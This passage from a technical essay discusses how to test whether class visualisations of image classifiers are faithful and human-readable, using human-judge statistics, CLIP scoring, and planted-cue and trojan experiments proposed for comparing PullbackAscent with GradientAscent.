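| PullbackAscent on a network with random weights | Whether people see objects that nobody trained the network to recognise |
| PullbackAscent on the trained network, with random weights on its outputs | Whether people see objects whatever the run aims for |

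The last set replaces a run with the regulariser alone, since PullbackAscent has no explicit regulariser. As with the shuffled-label networks, the score for the last two sets should be close to 10% whatever the pictures look like, so judges should also rate their confidence. If they are often confident but right only 10% of the time, the method is drawing convincing shapes unrelated to the target.

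With ten choices and 200 trials, guessing gives an average of 20 correct answers, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 4.2

Guessing would produce 28 or more correct answers out of 200 less than 5% of the time. A score of 28 (14%) would therefore show that the pictures contain some information about the target, but little more than that. A claim of sharp, recognisable features needs a much higher score. If judges got 120 right, their accuracy would be 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 53% to 67%. The test should also compare this score directly with the score for GradientAscent. If GradientAscent's pictures scored 40 out of 200, the difference would be 40 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4.5.

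The choice of classes affects how hard the task is. Among ten very different classes, a judge might pick "golf ball" because of a pale round blob, or "garbage truck" by elimination. Asking judges to describe the picture before they see the list helps detect such guesses, and so does a second study in which all ten classes are birds.

### Repeated judges and repeated pictures

The standard deviation of 4.2 assumes 200 independent answers. Suppose instead that ten judges all see the same 20 pictures. The pictures contain no information about their targets, but each happens to resemble one of the ten classes, and all the judges see the same resemblance. On each picture, either all ten judges are right or all ten are wrong. The expected score is still 20, but the standard deviation is now

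10 × √(20 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 13.4

A score of 40 or more would occur 13% of the time, although the simpler calculation puts it almost five standard deviations above chance.

Judges usually agree only partially. If m judges see each picture and their correct answers correlate at ρ, the variance of the number of correct answers is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as for independent answers. With ten judges per picture and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 2.8, which raises the standard deviation from 4.2 to 7.1. Showing 200 different pictures once each is therefore better than showing 20 pictures ten times each.

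Taking several answers from the same judge is less of a problem when testing whether judges beat chance, because a judge's habits can't help them guess random targets. It matters more when estimating how well people in general recognise the pictures, since four unusually observant judges could produce a high score. With 200 pairs of photograph and target, the four sets contain 800 pictures. Forty judges can cover them by seeing 20 each, five from every set, with no judge seeing the same photograph twice.

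A shuffle test handles both kinds of repetition. The experimenter keeps all the answers, reassigns the target names among the pictures at random several thousand times, and counts how often a shuffled score is at least as high as the real one. For comparing two methods, a logistic regression with a separate term for each judge and each photograph also accounts for the repetition. Neither analysis compensates for testing only a few classes, so a study with ten targets provides little information about the other 990 classes in ImageNet.

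### Predicting how a unit responds

People may recognise an object in a picture and still learn nothing about how the network behaves. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether synthetic images help people predict what activates single channels inside GoogLeNet. Participants saw images made with the method of Olah and colleagues that strongly or weakly activated a channel. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate the channel more. Another condition used photographs instead of the synthetic images.

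The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images, where guessing would give 50%. With photographs, they reached 92%, and their correct answers were 3.7 seconds faster on average. Without reference images, they were close to chance. A second experiment with 23 people replicated the advantage of photographs and found no significant difference between experts and lay participants. When people saw only one strongly activating image, they were right 73% of the time with a photograph and about 65% with a synthetic image.

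One objection is that the photographs had an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly meant to help people understand how a network treats natural images. This is a good reply if the goal is to predict a classifier's answers, and it makes photographs a demanding baseline for any class visualisation. Borowski and colleagues also chose test photographs with extreme activations to make the task as easy as possible, so 82% is closer to an upper limit than to a typical result.

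Advocates of synthetic images can still argue that photographs don't separate the possible causes of a channel's activation. Dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces, so a set of dog photographs doesn't reveal which of the two a channel responds to, whereas an optimised image might isolate the eye. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this argument in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel and covered part of each with a square. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

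Five groups of 50 crowd workers took part, each given a different kind of reference image or none. Participants were right about 67% of the time with synthetic images and 66% to 67% of the time with photographs or other references. Participants without reference images were right 60% of the time, so most of the 17-point advantage over guessing didn't come from the visualisations. Always choosing the copy that left the main object uncovered gave 63%, as did choosing the copy whose covered region had the least contrast.

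The experiment doesn't settle whether synthetic images isolate causes. The squares covered 40% of the image's width, too wide to separate an eye from the face around it, and accuracy varied a lot between channels. The two lead researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowd workers, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the workers' low scores.

Larger networks haven't made the task easier. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs were harder to interpret. Participants scored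 about 80% with photographs, but their scores fell sharply when the test images were less extreme.

In the same study, people did significantly better with synthetic images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than with those from an ordinary one. This supports the claim that robust training makes visualisations more useful as well as better looking, although photographs were still far more helpful. Part of GoogLeNet's good result may come from the visualisation method, since Zimmermann and colleagues point out that researchers had tuned its settings mainly on that network. They reduced this problem by running the optimisation on every network until it reached a comparable activation. A comparison of PullbackAscent and GradientAscent could similarly match how much each run raises the class score.

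These results concern inner units and visualisations made with long, regularised runs, so they don't directly predict how PullbackAscent would perform. But the task is easy to adapt to class scores. Judges would see two photographs of ostriches and choose the one with the higher ostrich score. Both photographs have to show ostriches, since otherwise anyone who knows the word could answer. All judges would get the class name. One group would get nothing else, a second would also see ten accentuations, and a third would see ten high-scoring photographs instead of the accentuations. The accentuations are useful if the second group does better than the first, and they justify the extra effort if the second group also does better than the third.

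### Using a second network as the judge

Human studies are slow, so researchers sometimes use another network to classify the pictures. For VITAL, Görgün and colleagues used CLIP, which compares images with text. They put each ImageNet class name into 80 sentences such as "a photo of a…", averaged CLIP's encodings of the sentences, and recorded which class's average was closest to the encoding of each picture. Random guessing among the thousand classes would be right 0.1% of the time.

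They also tested 42 people, following the protocol of Zimmermann and colleagues. The table gives both results for class visualisations of ResNet50. DeepInversion is another method for synthesising images from a trained classifier, and "Fourier" means ascent on wave coefficients.

| Pictures | CLIP chose the target class | People answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 69.1% | – |
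| VITAL | 66.6% | 100% |
| DeepInversion | 29.9% | 100% |
| MACO | 12.9% | 92.9% |
| Fourier | 6.7% | 90.5% |

CLIP had a much harder task, so the scores in the two columns can't be compared directly. The methods rank in a similar order in both columns, but the gaps between them differ. CLIP chose the target more than twice as often for VITAL as for DeepInversion, while people made no mistakes with either, so their task was too easy to show a difference between these two methods.

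The differences in human accuracy are also small. The percentages are consistent with 42 answers per method, so people would have got all 42 right with VITAL and 39 right with MACO. If three mistakes fell at random among those 84 answers, all three would fall on MACO 12% of the time. The study also covered only four classes.

Görgün and colleagues ran a separate study with 58 volunteers. In one part, participants read a word and rated how well a picture matched it, so the word could influence what they saw. In another part, which was closer to free recognition, they described unlabelled pictures in their own words, and different participants saw different methods' pictures of the same class. VITAL did better in nearly all cases. The descriptions are stronger evidence than the ratings that its pictures are human-aligned.

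CLIP's judgements can differ from people's because CLIP has its own biases. It scored 68.2% on VITAL's pictures of one vision transformer, ViT-L-16, and 64.8% on real photographs. VITAL matches typical features of a class, and a picture that concentrates those features may be easier for CLIP to classify than a photograph of a half-hidden animal in a cluttered scene. The higher score therefore doesn't mean that the pictures are clearer than photographs.

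Results on image size also give a reason to doubt the CLIP score, though a less clear one. Görgün and colleagues found MACO pictures easier to read at 1,024 pixels across than at 224, even though CLIP's success rate fell from 12.9% to 1.6%. They treat the improvement in readability as subjective, but the CLIP score was supposed to estimate whether people can read the pictures. However, ResNet50 itself assigned only 2.1% of the larger pictures to the target class, so CLIP wasn't the only network to do badly on them.

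A second network can also score a picture too highly. If an adversarial perturbation also works on CLIP, CLIP would count the picture as an "ostrich" even though no person could see one. The problem is worse for Direct Ascent Synthesis, because it optimises pictures to raise the same CLIP similarity scores that would be used to judge them. Conversely, a network that scores photograph-like images higher will give low marks to a picture that correctly shows an odd feature of the classifier.

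Accentuations are also hard to test with CLIP, because a church with an ostrich's neck painted across it is still mostly a church, and CLIP may label it as one even if everyone can see the neck. A difference image avoids this problem but looks unlike CLIP's training images. It would be better to record how much CLIP's score for "ostrich" changes between the original and the altered photograph, and to compare that with the change from GradientAscent.

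Before relying on such a score, an experimenter should collect human answers for a sample of the pictures and measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

With ten equally common answers, chance agreement is 10%, so observed agreement of 64% gives κ = 0.6. Agreement between two people is a realistic target. In the occlusion study, Zimmermann and colleagues found a κ no higher than 0.40 between participants. If people agree with one another only that much, a low κ for CLIP doesn't mean it is a worse judge than a person.

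### Planting a cue

Nobody has a full list of the features an ordinary network uses, so neither people nor CLIP can check a picture against them. Planting a cue provides part of that list. Researchers already use planted cues to test other explanation methods, and several experiments described earlier also had a known answer, such as the one in which Shah and colleagues placed meaningless squares beside digits. Those experiments tested whether a method could locate the important pixels, but an accentuation should also show what the cue looks like.

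Suppose a training set has ten classes of 1,000 photographs each, and one class is churches. The experimenter pastes a small patch of magenta and green stripes at a random position on 800 of the church photographs, then trains a network. Stripes now predict "church", and they are probably easier to learn than steeples. A control network trains on the same photographs with 80 patches in each class, so the total number of patches is the same but they don't predict any class.

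The next step is to paste the patch onto new photographs of golf balls to confirm that the network uses the cue. If the network classifies 90% of them as "church" and the control network classifies 1% that way, only the first network relies on the stripes. Without this check, a visualisation that lacks stripes could mean either that the visualisation is unfaithful or that the network did not learn to use them.

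The experimenter then runs the visualisation towards "church" on both networks, starting from photographs without the patch, and asks judges to describe what they see. If 70% of the descriptions mention stripes for the first network and 5% for the control, the visualisation has revealed the cue. If the figure is 70% for both, stripes appear whether or not the network relies on them, and the visualisation would mislead anyone using it to find faults.

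Judges find it much easier to pick the planted pattern from a list of ten than to notice it unprompted, and someone auditing a real network has no list. It is best to ask judges for a free description before showing them the list, and to report both results.

A trojan, or backdoor, is a cue planted for a hostile purpose. An attacker pastes a trigger onto a few training photographs from various classes and labels them all "church". The trained network classifies ordinary photographs normally but labels photographs with the trigger "church", so its accuracy on clean photographs doesn't reveal the trojan. The hidden behaviour is real, unlike the false visualisations that Geirhos and colleagues built into networks, so a good visualisation should show it.

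Photographs are again a serious baseline. Anyone who can look through the training photographs of churches will see stripes on 80% of them and won't need a visualisation. A harder and more useful test is to show the judges only photographs without the stripes. A company is in this position when it deploys a network that somebody else trained on private data.

### Cues that look unnatural

Magenta and green stripes are a better planted cue than something natural, such as a lawn in front of each church. If the visualisation shows grass, the grass could have come from the network, from a prior based on photographs, or from the judges' idea of what a churchyard looks like. But if stripes appear for the network that relies on them and not for the control network, they almost certainly come from what the network learned in training.

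Unnatural cues also bring the two claims made for class visualisations, faithfulness and human alignment, into conflict. A faithful picture of this network's "church" must contain stripes, even though they may baffle a judge who expects a church. A method that always produces a steeple would score well for human alignment but would hide the network's reliance on stripes.

Natural-image priors can suppress the cue in different ways. Stripes 4 pixels wide repeat 28 times across a 224-pixel image. With the 1/f weighting described earlier, the amplitude of a wave that repeats 28 times changes only 1/196 as much per step as that of a wave that repeats twice, given equal gradients. MACO fixes the strength of every frequency, so it can draw fine stripes in one place using only the small amount of energy that photographs have at those frequencies. A diffusion model might turn the stripes into something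 plausible, such as a stained-glass window. This would look better than the stripes but could lead an auditor to conclude that the network had learned about churches.

VITAL's images could be misleading because the method copies the statistics of its reference photographs. If those photographs contain the patch, stripes may appear even for the control network, whose early layers still respond to them. If the photographs don't contain the patch, the stripes may be missing even for the network that depends on them.

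When a method fails to show the planted stripes, the experimenter should repeat the run without the prior. If the stripes then appear, the prior was suppressing them; otherwise, the ascent never found them.

### A planted-cue test for PullbackAscent

PullbackAscent has no penalty on stripes and no store of natural images, so it should have an advantage over strongly regularised methods. It has a weakness of a different kind, because a unit that detects the cue may be firmly shut on a photograph without it. A small example shows how this affects the direction of the run. Let x₁ be the amount of steeple in an image and x₂ the amount of stripes, and let the church score be

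s = ReLU(x₁) + 3 · ReLU(x₂ − 1)

Once the amount of stripes exceeds 1, adding stripes raises the score three times as fast as adding steeple. The table covers images with x₁ = 1 and different amounts of stripes. Each cell lists the weight on steeple, then the weight on stripes.

| Stripes already in the image | Gradient | Soft pullback, τ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0.95, 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.95, 0.61 |
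| 0.8 | 1, 0 | 0.95, 1.11 |
| 1.2 | 1, 3 | 0.95, 1.89 |

On an image without stripes, the soft pullback draws mostly steeple, so a viewer would probably think that the network recognises churches in the normal way. But it also draws some stripes, which the gradient omits until the unit opens. Repeated steps could strengthen them. A test with a planted cue might therefore provide the best evidence yet for softened gates, if PullbackAscent revealed cues that GradientAscent missed. The test could also show that both methods miss a trojan with a high threshold.

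The following design is a proposal that nobody has validated.

1. Choose six unnatural cues and six natural ones, and give each a target class among the ten in Imagenette. For each cue, train one ResNet50 with the cue planted in its target class and one control network with the cue spread evenly.
2. Keep only the networks that demonstrably rely on their cue. Check that PullbackAscent draws recognisable features of ordinary classes on the control networks, since a network trained on ten classes may give poor pictures for other reasons.
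3. Start from held-out photographs that don't show the target class. Use them as they are, and also with the cue added at 10%, 25% and 50% of its normal contrast.
4. Run PullbackAscent and GradientAscent with the same settings, along with one method that has a strong natural-image prior.
5. Show judges the difference images without labels. Ask for a description first and then for a choice from ten possible cues.

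Adding the faint cue makes the test easier to pass by accident, because part of the pattern is already in the photograph. Judges should therefore see only the change the run made, before clipping, and the control network should receive the same photographs.

Since the experimenter knows the cue exactly, a computer can also search for it. It slides the striped pattern across the difference image, computes the cosine at every position and keeps the highest value. Even noise will partly match the pattern somewhere, so the value is only meaningful when compared with the control network's. If the computer finds the stripes but the judges don't, the run has responded to the cue without making it visible to people.

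The number of cues limits what the results can show, however many photographs and judges there are. If the two methods were equally good, the probability that PullbackAscent would reveal each of the six unnatural cues more often than GradientAscent would be 1 in 64. A four-to-two split would be very weak evidence that either method is better.

Comparing natural and unnatural cues could also show whether the softened gates favour content that people expect. Readers have suspected such an implicit prior because PullbackAscent's pictures are human-aligned. If the method revealed lawns but not stripes, the gates would seem to have this prior. If it revealed both equally well, the suspicion would be much harder to maintain. Satkiewicz and colleagues report no test with planted cues in the latest version of their paper.
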